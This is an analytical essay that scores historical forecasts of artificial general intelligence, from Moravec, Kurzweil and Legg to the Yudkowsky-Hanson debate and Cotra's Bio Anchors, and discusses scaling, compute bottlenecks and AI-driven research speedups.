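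Training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Problems with checkable answers

Since 2025, developers have relied much more on training data that models produce themselves. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that practiced on math and programming problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and training made solutions like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions from people at this stage. The model's score on a high-school math contest rose from about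 16 to 71 percent.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

If a model has a one in a million chance of solving a problem, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model learns nothing. R1-Zero could start practicing because it had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. In 2025, other researchers went further and had a model invent its own programming problems, which a computer could check by running the code. They also started with a model trained on text.

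By 2026 developers were using the same method for longer jobs, in simulated websites and offices where a program can check whether the work is done. People still have to build many of these simulations and decide what counts as success. This takes a lot of manual work, but they are writing tests rather than writing down what the model should know.

### What became of the designed minds

OpenCog's parts never helped each other enough to produce general intelligence. Goertzel's team rebuilt it as OpenCog Hyperon and released an early version in 2024. Goertzel now sees language models as useful parts for such a system, though not as a route to AGI by themselves. Wang's NARS is also still a research project. Around 2019 its developers worked with Cisco on monitoring street traffic through cameras. A neural network recognized the cars and pedestrians, and NARS reasoned about what they were doing.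 Neither system has come near language models on the tests most researchers use.

One reason is that a designer has to decide how the parts will communicate. In OpenCog, the logical process could use a pattern found by the evolutionary process only if somebody had designed a format that worked for both. In a transformer, training adjusts all the layers together to reduce one error, so each layer comes to produce output the next can use. Goertzel may have been right that a mind's parts need to help each other, but training turned out to be an easier way to achieve this than design.

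Training also made progress easier to see. Goertzel and Wigmore had warned that a half-built mind might show almost no ability, leaving its sponsors with nothing to judge. A language model's error, by contrast, falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute. Hoffmann and colleagues could use models with at most 16 billion parameters to work out how to build one with 70 billion. A company therefore had some idea of how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

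The comparison is not a fair experiment, since nobody has spent GPT-4's budget on OpenCog. But language models got large budgets only after smaller ones had shown good results, and GPT-2 was cheap enough that a small AGI project could have afforded to train it.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers usually work as though their computers will never get faster. On that assumption, the best way to improve a program during a project of a few years is to build in what they know about the problem. Over a longer time, however, compute becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake programs that rely on built-in knowledge.

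Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a 1970s competition, speech recognition methods that built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, which proved useless once others combined large-scale search with learning from self-play. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving with more compute, and that researchers should build in only those.

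gwern adds a reason why this was so hard to see in advance. On small computers with little data, built-in knowledge is a "sweet shortcut" that makes a program perform better. The most general methods look worst at that stage, so they attract the least money and few people find out how well they would do at a larger scale.

Six days after Sutton's essay, Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. The networks that did well in vision had a built-in assumption that an object stays the same when it moves to another part of the picture, and people had also designed the networks and collected their training data. Brooks also objected to the vast amounts of data and electricity the networks used, since children need much less of both, and pointed out that Moore's law was slowing.

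Brooks was right about the cost, but companies were willing to pay it. His point about vision has become weaker, because the built-in assumption was a shortcut in gwern's sense. In 2020 researchers at Google found that a transformer without most of that assumption did worse than the older networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

A harder problem for Sutton is that some general methods are better than others, and his advice to use them doesn't identify which one to invent. The LSTM and the transformer both learn from data, but the transformer makes far better use of large amounts of compute.

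Language models are also an awkward example of his lesson. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". GPT-3 learned by a general method, but it learned largely what people had already discovered and written down. Sutton has not embraced such models as a triumph of his idea. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data (training examples that models generate) "a big mistake".

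### Parts around the network

An AI agent of 2026 usually has other parts besides its network. It may keep notes between sessions, use a web browser and run programs. It also works in a loop, making a plan, taking a step, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. In 2023 researchers at Princeton described such agents in terms borrowed from Soar and similar designs, with a working memory, several kinds of long-term memory and a repeated cycle of decisions. The resemblance could mean that the AGI researchers were right about architecture after all, and that the network was the part they had been missing.

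This view has some merit. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it retains nothing from last week's work unless something outside it stores a record. A calculator also multiplies long numbers more reliably than a neural network does. Lenat and Marcus proposed pairing a language model with a reasoning system that would catch its false statements. Proof checkers and software tests now do this in mathematics and programming, though nobody has an equally dependable checker for common sense.

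But most of the ability is still in the network. A good language model can explain a contract or write a program without the notes, tools and loop, while the rest of the agent can do almost nothing without the model. In Soar, by contrast, the rules held much of the knowledge of how to solve a problem. The parts of an agent are also easy to connect because notes and tool instructions can be in ordinary English, whereas OpenCog's designers needed a special shared language.

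Developers have also moved some of the structure into the network. In 2022 users often had to tell a model to reason step by step, but by 2025 developers were training models to do so unprompted. Memory may move into the network too if somebody finds a good method for continual learning. Today's agents have a cognitive architecture, but it is simple, and it did not create the general ability that its parts rely on.

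### Who won the 2008 debate?

Yudkowsky thought the first good evidence came from Go. In October 2017 he wrote about DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay for his research institute, MIRI. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, learned without human games, and passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

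Hanson had expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized components from different companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human knowledge of Go, and that the program had become simpler and stronger. He admitted he would not have predicted AlphaGo himself and had lost money betting against such fast progress.

He gave architecture too much credit. He noted that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's TPU chips, but it used those four to play after it had been trained. During its three days of training, the program played 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 200 moves per game, one machine with four chips would have needed about 12 years, so DeepMind must have used something like 1,500 such machines. Marcus objected in 2018 that the program also had a lot built in, including its method of searching through moves.

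Hanson had already answered a similar claim about the first AlphaGo. In *How Different AGI Software*, he granted that one innovation can sometimes matter a great deal to a product, but said that most value comes from many small ones. He now replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a fast way to sort lists. Programmers had many such tools that beat people at particular jobs, he said, but still had to combine them in complicated ways to solve most real problems. He thought progress, averaged over all kinds of work, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

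That was a reasonable answer about a program that could only play Go. One reader who leaned toward Hanson's side said it would be more convincing if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complicated. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that seeing big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence.

Language models have since provided much of this evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that many of the same things could be said about GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard design with a lot of compute had beaten many kinds of specialized programs. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

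Yudkowsky later wrote that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He was surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalize. His judgment of Hanson is fair, but he leaves out what he himself got wrong. In 2008 he had rejected neural networks for his own work and expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for thirty years hears about 220 million, while Chinchilla's training text had over 4,000 times as many. Another forum member thought deep learning's success was mostly a separate matter that contradicted both men, which seems closer to the truth.

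| Expectation in 2008 | Who held it | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fairly simple design can learn many skills from raw data | Yudkowsky, against Hanson | Right |
| A capable AI needs an enormous amount of content | Hanson | Right, but it came from ordinary text |
| Machines will be able to use Cyc well before they can use human writing | Hanson | Wrong |
| A well-designed AI needs less data and computation than a person | Yudkowsky | Wrong for the systems people have built |
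| Success requires a deep understanding of intelligence | Yudkowsky | Mostly wrong |
| Competing projects stay fairly close to each other | Hanson | Right |
| One project shoots ahead, perhaps within a week | Yudkowsky | Has not happened |

The last two results are the least settled. GPT-5 and Grok 4, from rival companies, were about equally good, as Hanson would have expected. But Yudkowsky expected the sudden jump to begin once an AI could improve its own design well enough, and he now thinks scaling alone could produce very capable systems before then.

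## How each forecaster scores

None of the eleven forecasters below gets a good mark in every column. Bostrom and Legg did best among those who tried to explain both how AGI would come about and when. Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers who argued for the importance of data, has the fewest misses, but he predicted the least. Every predicted date for AGI is still open, because as of December 2026 no system could do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

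| Forecaster | Quantity | Order | Mechanism | Date of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Right on speed, wrong on memory | Mixed | Partly right | Open (by 2040) |
| Kurzweil | Right on supercomputers, wrong on $1,000 machines | Right so far | Wrong | Open (2029) |
| Bostrom | Right | – | Mostly right | Open (a case for 2033) |
| Legg | Close | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Open (mean of 2028) |
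| McCarthy | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | – |
| Hawkins | – | Wrong so far | Partly right | – |
| Yudkowsky | Wrong so far | Mostly wrong | Mixed | – |
| Hanson | Right, but he gave no figure | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Open (perhaps centuries) |
| Goertzel | – | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | – |
| Norvig | Right | Right | Right | – |
| Allen | – | Partly right | Mostly wrong | Open (not by 2045) |

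A dash means the works discussed so far contain no claim definite enough to score. "Wrong so far" is for claims that a later discovery could still prove right. Nobody can prove that a computer from 1977 couldn't run a mind if somebody found the right program. McCarthy was more accurate about chess than his row suggests. As he predicted, better methods have greatly reduced the computation a program needs to play well, though modern programs still search far more positions than a person does.

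Moravec is hard to score on whether cheap hardware would come before AGI. Read literally, his prediction is right so far, because a cheap machine that matches his estimate of the brain's computing power went on sale in 2025 and AGI has not arrived. But he expected a robot industry to develop minds on such machines, and instead companies built very capable programs on shared computers before the cheap machines existed.

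Bostrom gets no mark for order because his range for the brain's computing power was too wide to settle whether hardware or software would come first. He guessed the software would be ready in 2012, but the hardware was ready in 2005 by his lower figure and after 2012 by his upper one. Legg thought in 2009 that computing power was no longer the issue, but that year's computers were far too slow to train a model like Chinchilla. He is scored "mostly wrong" rather than entirely wrong because he expected the first successful methods to be wasteful and thought faster computers would help.

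On mechanism, Bostrom expected a large network with a few learning rules and plenty of input. That fairly describes a language model, though developers didn't take the rules from the brain and the input was mostly text. Hawkins thought the cortex predicts what comes next and uses the same algorithm everywhere. Language models also learn by prediction, and they repeat one kind of layer many times. But researchers were building statistical models that predicted the next word before his book came out, so he gets only partial credit.

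Yudkowsky scores higher than Hanson for mechanism because he was closer to the truth in their 2008 debate about how simple a design could be, but his mark is only "mixed" because he rejected neural networks. Allen and Greaves seem to have been right that brain science would lag behind hardware, but the lag mattered less than they thought because developers made great progress without understanding the brain.

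### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

In Yudkowsky's imagined argument, Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010. If he did predict that, his date would be wrong instead of open. The forecast comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the comments, gwern objected that Moravec had dated only the hardware and had not committed to how long people would take to make use of it. But gwern was describing the 1998 article, and Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have changed his argument after ten more years had made his earlier prediction look less likely.

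Christiano thought this was uncharitable and probably based on a misreading. He found a passage in the 1988 book where Moravec projected the price of a computer that does 10 trillion operations per second, Moravec's figure for the brain at the time. If progress continued at the same rate, it would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Based on the surrounding text, Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between those years, with a wide margin of error.

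The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found that the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", on page 68, referred to the computing power of a personal computer. Another reader had cited it as a prediction of human-level machines by 2028. The closest thing he found to a date for human-level intelligence was on page 70, where Moravec describes a robot that will work alongside people "in half a century", which would be 2038. That robot reasons far better than a person, and sees and moves roughly as well as one.

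That fits what Moravec said later. *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile (Platt, 1995), reported that Moravec expected robots to reach human-level intelligence by 2040, and he gave the same date himself a few years afterward. So the critics are right that Yudkowsky treated a date for hardware as a date for AI. Yudkowsky's broader complaint, that nobody can predict when AI will arrive from an estimate of the brain's speed, doesn't depend on this mistake.

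Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many older AI forecasts to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that people often exaggerate the hype of the 1950s and 1960s. For example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

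In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

### Legg's dates

Legg's forecast is easier to score because he gave a probability distribution. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he recalled that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more carefully in 2009, the most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90 percent range ran from 2018 to 2036.

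At the end of 2011, Legg kept the same mode and mean and described the curve as log-normal, a shape with a long tail of late dates. This is enough to work out how much of his probability has already passed. Counting from the end of 2011, the middle of 2025 was 13.5 years away and the middle of 2028 was 16.5. For a log-normal curve with spread $\sigma$,

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}} = e^{1.5\sigma^2} = \frac{16.5}{13.5},$$

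so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13. The median is the mode multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2}$, or about 15.4 years, which falls in mid-2027. By December 2026, a little under half of Legg's probability had passed without AGI, so its absence counts only slightly against him.

In a 2011 interview, he gave a late arrival a higher probability than he had in 2009. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming no great war or disaster. His 2009 forecast implied only about a 5 percent chance that AGI would come after 2036.

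By December 2026, AI had come much closer to matching Legg's timeline than most researchers in 2009 would have expected. The best systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still failed at a lot of work that people do routinely.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, with $20,000 at stake, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, so he has three more years. Whether one has already passed depends on how demanding the test is, because fooling someone in a short chat is much easier than fooling people who know what language models get wrong and can ask questions for hours.

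### The proto-AGI of 2019

Legg added a nearer forecast in December 2011. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

| What the system had to do | Where AI stood at the end of 2019 |
| --- | --- |
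| Basic vision | Done: neural networks had sorted photographs well since 2012 |
| Basic sound processing | Done: neural networks could transcribe speech on a phone |
| Basic movement control | Done: a network at OpenAI could turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand |
| Basic language | Done: GPT-2 wrote readable paragraphs |
| Learn these abilities from data or practice | Mostly done, separately for each ability |
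| Solve simple problems, including new ones | Partly done: GPT-2 could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for, often badly |
| Combine everything in one system | Not done |

Legg was right about the separate abilities but wrong about their combination, which was the point of his forecast. In 2022 DeepMind, the company he had co-founded, presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato is the best candidate for his proto-AGI, but it came about two and a half years late and couldn't process sound. In 2025 Google adapted its Gemini model, which could already handle sound, to control robots. If proto-AGI has to include hearing, it arrived more than five years later than Legg predicted.

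A team could perhaps have met Legg's deadline by training one network on all four kinds of data in 2019, since a transformer can process anything that can be turned into a sequence of numbers. Few people were trying, because researchers got better results by working on one ability at a time, so the lack of a combined system doesn't show that nobody could have built one. But Legg forecast that such a system would exist, and it arrived after his deadline.

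Another prediction Legg made in 2011 looks better. He thought the people who built a human-level AGI were more likely than the machine itself to take it well past human level, and that it would probably improve itself only after that. The first half is still untested, but people have done most of the scaling so far. He also expected those people to understand how their system worked, but today's developers only partly understand theirs.

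### What Moravec thinks he got wrong

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after his second book and concentrated on Seegrid, an industrial robot company he had founded. In April 2026 he agreed to an interview for *New York* magazine. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interview, describes him at 77 as retired, ill and spending much of his day talking to ChatGPT about starships and nuclear power. He said AI was roughly on track and the rest would not take long.

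Moravec also admitted that he had made a large mistake in expecting an advanced AI to be made of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with rules about what it could and could not do. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, worked on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take his ideas seriously because he thought nobody knew enough about the brain to copy it. He compared building a neural network to building an airport out of bamboo and expecting planes to land. He was astonished when ChatGPT, in his view, passed the Turing test almost overnight.

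This supports giving Moravec a lower score on mechanism, but the interview makes his record look worse than it was. By 1998 he had foreseen learning, at least as a way to tune and extend a program. He did not foresee that a single network could develop most of its abilities from data, without people first dividing the mind into modules.

The mistake also undermines another part of his forecast. Moravec had imagined robots as humanity's children, who would support their aging parents for a while before going their own way. He had assumed that people would write every detail of the robots' motives into their programs. Neural networks don't allow that kind of control, and he now expects that people will have to give way to the robots in any case.

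Moravec's dates for robots were much too early. Platt's profile gives 2010 as the date by which universal robots would be doing complicated work. According to Huxiu, Moravec said that his current robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. A robot that cleans floors is far less capable than a universal robot, and even that came decades later than he had hoped. AI is therefore on track only for the kinds of thinking that don't need a body, which he had expected to develop alongside robots.

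gwern had wanted to interview Moravec for years and sent a list of questions for the journalist to ask. One of them, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, was what the old forecasts had underweighted most, with suggestions ranging from memory speed and training data to energy and "economic willingness to spend". Willingness to spend seems the best answer, given that larger budgets added more to training compute than cheaper chips did.

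### How others have graded the forecasters

Kurzweil's forecasts have been graded the most, partly because he made many of them and grades himself generously. In 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He called 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94 percent. In a longer list he claimed 127 out of 147, or 86 percent.

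Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, got a very different result. He divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. According to his methods post, each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all skip the same ones. A second group rated the statements on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points. In 2020 another 34 people rated 105 statements Kurzweil had made about 2019.

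| Who graded | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers came mostly from online forums with an interest in the future, and they knew whose predictions they were rating. They may have been harsh, or unaware of products that existed, but that can't explain the whole difference between 86 percent and 42 percent.

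Loose wording accounts for much of it. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, looks at how Kurzweil defended predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil had written that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009 and insisted that they were. But according to a 2008 market survey, they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015. When critics pointed out that hardly anyone wore glasses with built-in displays, he replied that a few such products existed and that he had never said they would be common.

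A reader who had graded some of the earlier predictions noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. By 2019, for example, people were using speech recognition and translation apps, and neural networks were widely used, but nobody was making computer chips out of carbon nanotubes. This pattern is odd for somebody who based his forecasts on hardware. It also only partly fits his row in the table, since he was wrong about how people would develop the software for AGI.

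Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasts on a larger scale in 2012. They distinguished predictions with dates from several other kinds, including plans and claims about obstacles. A plan is a claim that people will succeed if they try a certain method, such as scanning a brain and simulating it. A claim about obstacles might be that AI needs a new theory of knowledge. Kurzweil offered both a date and a plan. McCarthy and Hawkins mostly made claims about obstacles, so there are no dates to score.

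Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because some people were in both groups. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* found that the overlap included Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and two other people. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently sorted forecasts by whether the forecaster relied on unexplained expert opinion, instead of by whether the forecaster was an expert.

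### Would a different marker give different marks?

Hindsight is most likely to bias the marks for mechanism, because we now know which ideas to look for. Of the techniques Legg thought might do the job of the cortex, only deep belief networks led toward today's methods, and researchers later stopped using them. A strict marker would give Legg a "mixed" and might give Bostrom the same, since he expected the learning rules to come from the brain. A generous marker could give Kurzweil some credit because neural networks were inspired by neurons. Norvig's mark would stay the same either way.

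Changing the definition of AGI would affect the dates more. If GPT-4 counts, AGI arrived in 2023. That is within Legg's range and two years before his most likely year, but six years before Kurzweil's date. Moravec would also lose his partial credit for order. If AGI comes after 2045, Allen was right and the other three were wrong. Legg predicted in 2009 that skeptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. They may well do so, but he could also use that prediction to claim success if AGI had not happened.

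A forecast's score also depends on how the marker divides it up. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. *Assessing Kurzweil* counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first as false and the second as true, which gives Kurzweil 50 percent even though the intelligent roads didn't exist.

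The table has a similar weakness, because Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg all get at least some credit for quantity by extending the same trend in computer speed. If chip progress had stopped in 2005, all four would have been wrong, so their marks are closer to one success than to four. The forecasters weren't independent in other ways either, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson discussed Moravec's ideas on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and Moravec's work strongly influenced Kurzweil's curves.

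The choice of forecasters also favors people who took AGI seriously. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five cases, including two philosophers critical of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Of the eleven forecasters here, only Allen argued mainly that AGI would take a long time. Larger collections have similar gaps. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one collection came from early AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom the writer Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

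Starting the list in 1998 helps the compute camp in particular, because it leaves out people who had made similar arguments earlier and been wrong. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that building one with a baby's intelligence would then mainly require spending many times as much, and that people could educate it until it designed a better machine. Good expected this in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

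A generous marker could still count Good's cost estimate as correct. He put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. In today's money, that is about $5 billion, and the low end of his range is about $500 million, roughly what the most expensive training runs now cost.

Muehlhauser also found a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, and 32 percent in 20 to 50 years. The 42 percent who answered "more than 50 years" were right.

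## What the record says about bottleneck arguments made today

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the hardware-first method a new trial. Her forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy became known as Bio Anchors, short for "biological anchors". Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train one, and she also allowed for better methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places her in a line that begins with Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. (It also repeats the disputed story that Moravec once forecast AGI for 2010.)

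### Bio Anchors

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One of the lower guesses was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. The highest was the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, nearly all of it by tiny worms called nematodes. Most of the weight went to guesses in between, which were based on the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. That amount depends on how far ahead the network has to plan, so she calculated it for seconds, weeks and years.

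She then projected how much compute developers could buy and how efficiently they would use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

By early 2026 that median looked much too late to many people who follow AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, went back to see which inputs had been wrong. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. Figures from Epoch AI put the real growth at 10.7-fold. (Alexander writes that she expected 3.6-fold, apparently a slip, since her separate inputs multiply to about 2.4.)

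He puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes a rough check possible. At Cotra's rate, effective compute grows by a factor of $10^{12}$ in

$$\frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 2.4} \approx 32 \text{ years},$$

and 32 years from 2020 is 2052. The table repeats this calculation with one or both inputs corrected.

| Inputs | Growth in compute per year | Improvement in methods per year | $10^{12}$ reached |
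| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 1.85-fold | 1.3-fold | 2052 |
| Only methods corrected | 1.85-fold | 3.0-fold | 2036 |
| Only compute corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 2032 |

The match with Cotra's median is partly luck, because her model averaged many scenarios. But the last row is close to 2030, which another analyst, John Crox, got by putting Epoch AI's figures into a successor to her model. Alexander mainly blames methods, but by this arithmetic, underestimating compute accounts for nearly as many years of her error. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she left out the growing length of training runs, and her smaller errors were all in the same direction.

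Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but could not yet aim at human-level AI. If she had kept the 16 months, the calculation above would give 2044. So about half of the error in this input came from her adjustment, and the rest from relying on an image-recognition test, where progress was slower than in the leading language models.

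A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that she would have changed something else if this input had made the date look too early. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose, because she had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work from. The reader answered that she must have had some room, since she later found about five other reasons to shorten her forecast.

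Her comparison of machines with brains was weak too. She guessed that the methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an observation by another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about the basis for this estimate. Cotra had compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and had looked at the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

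### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can tell this comparison is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power looked sensible only because people knew so little about either.

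He also argued that a forecast that assumes today's approach will probably be too late, because people keep finding more efficient ways to build AI. He mentioned mixture-of-experts designs as a possible example, though he didn't expect much from them. Many leading developers now use them. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which fit the writer Charles Platt's observation that people who forecast human-level AI always seem to put it thirty years ahead.

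Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but the comparison with energy now looks too strong. Training compute has been a useful guide to what models can do, and developers have not abandoned large neural networks for something that uses compute in a completely different way. Alexander still gives Yudkowsky credit for a more careful version of the argument, which was that AI would arrive before Cotra's date either because deep learning paid off sooner than she thought or because somebody found a better approach in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning paid off sooner.

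In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended forecasts that use compute, labor and time together but give compute "pride of place", since it had changed the most. Cotra did roughly that. But the largest input may not be the one that decides how good a forecast is. Progress in methods was, and still is, the hardest input to measure. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses, the date in the table's last row moves from 2032 to 2028.

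### Chips for experiments

AI companies want AI systems to take over AI research. If they succeed, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips, because a company can copy a program but has to wait for factories to make chips. The strongest argument for a compute bottleneck is that new methods come from experiments, which need compute. Even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they shared one small computer.

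How much they would get done depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $C$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labor, and both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. In the table, labor grows while compute stays at 1.

| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
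| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 times the output | 2,550 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to $\rho = -0.2$, which Tom Davidson examined in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With that value, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress by about 30 times at most. That limit wouldn't reassure anyone who hopes compute will keep progress slow, because at thirty times today's pace the field would make a decade of progress in four months.

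The formula is also unreliable when its inputs vary over a very wide range. It treats compute and labor alike, so it implies that unlimited compute would let researchers get at most 32 times as much done. But a 1977 laboratory with one 1-MIPS computer would have needed about ten billion years to train GPT-3. Better hardware has therefore increased what language-model researchers can do by far more than a factor of 32.

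Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labor were substitutes in their first model but complements in their second, which accounted for the growing size of the best AI models.

For example, if a company's compute grows fivefold but its largest model also takes five times as much compute to train, it can run five times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones. Whether the extra compute helps its researchers depends on which kind of experiment they need. Some of the best methods, such as the transformer, show their full value only in large models, which suggests that researchers need full-sized experiments. But they can also learn a lot from small models and extrapolate, as Hoffmann and colleagues did before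 they trained Chinchilla.

Human labor could also run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves aside limits on experiments and models how AI takes over the work of human researchers. It separates AI that does the same work more cheaply from AI that can do more kinds of work. When every kind of work is necessary, making AI cheaper helps less and less, because people still have to do the work AI can't. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

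AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so they compete with their own experiments for compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, inference and training as three separate possible bottlenecks.

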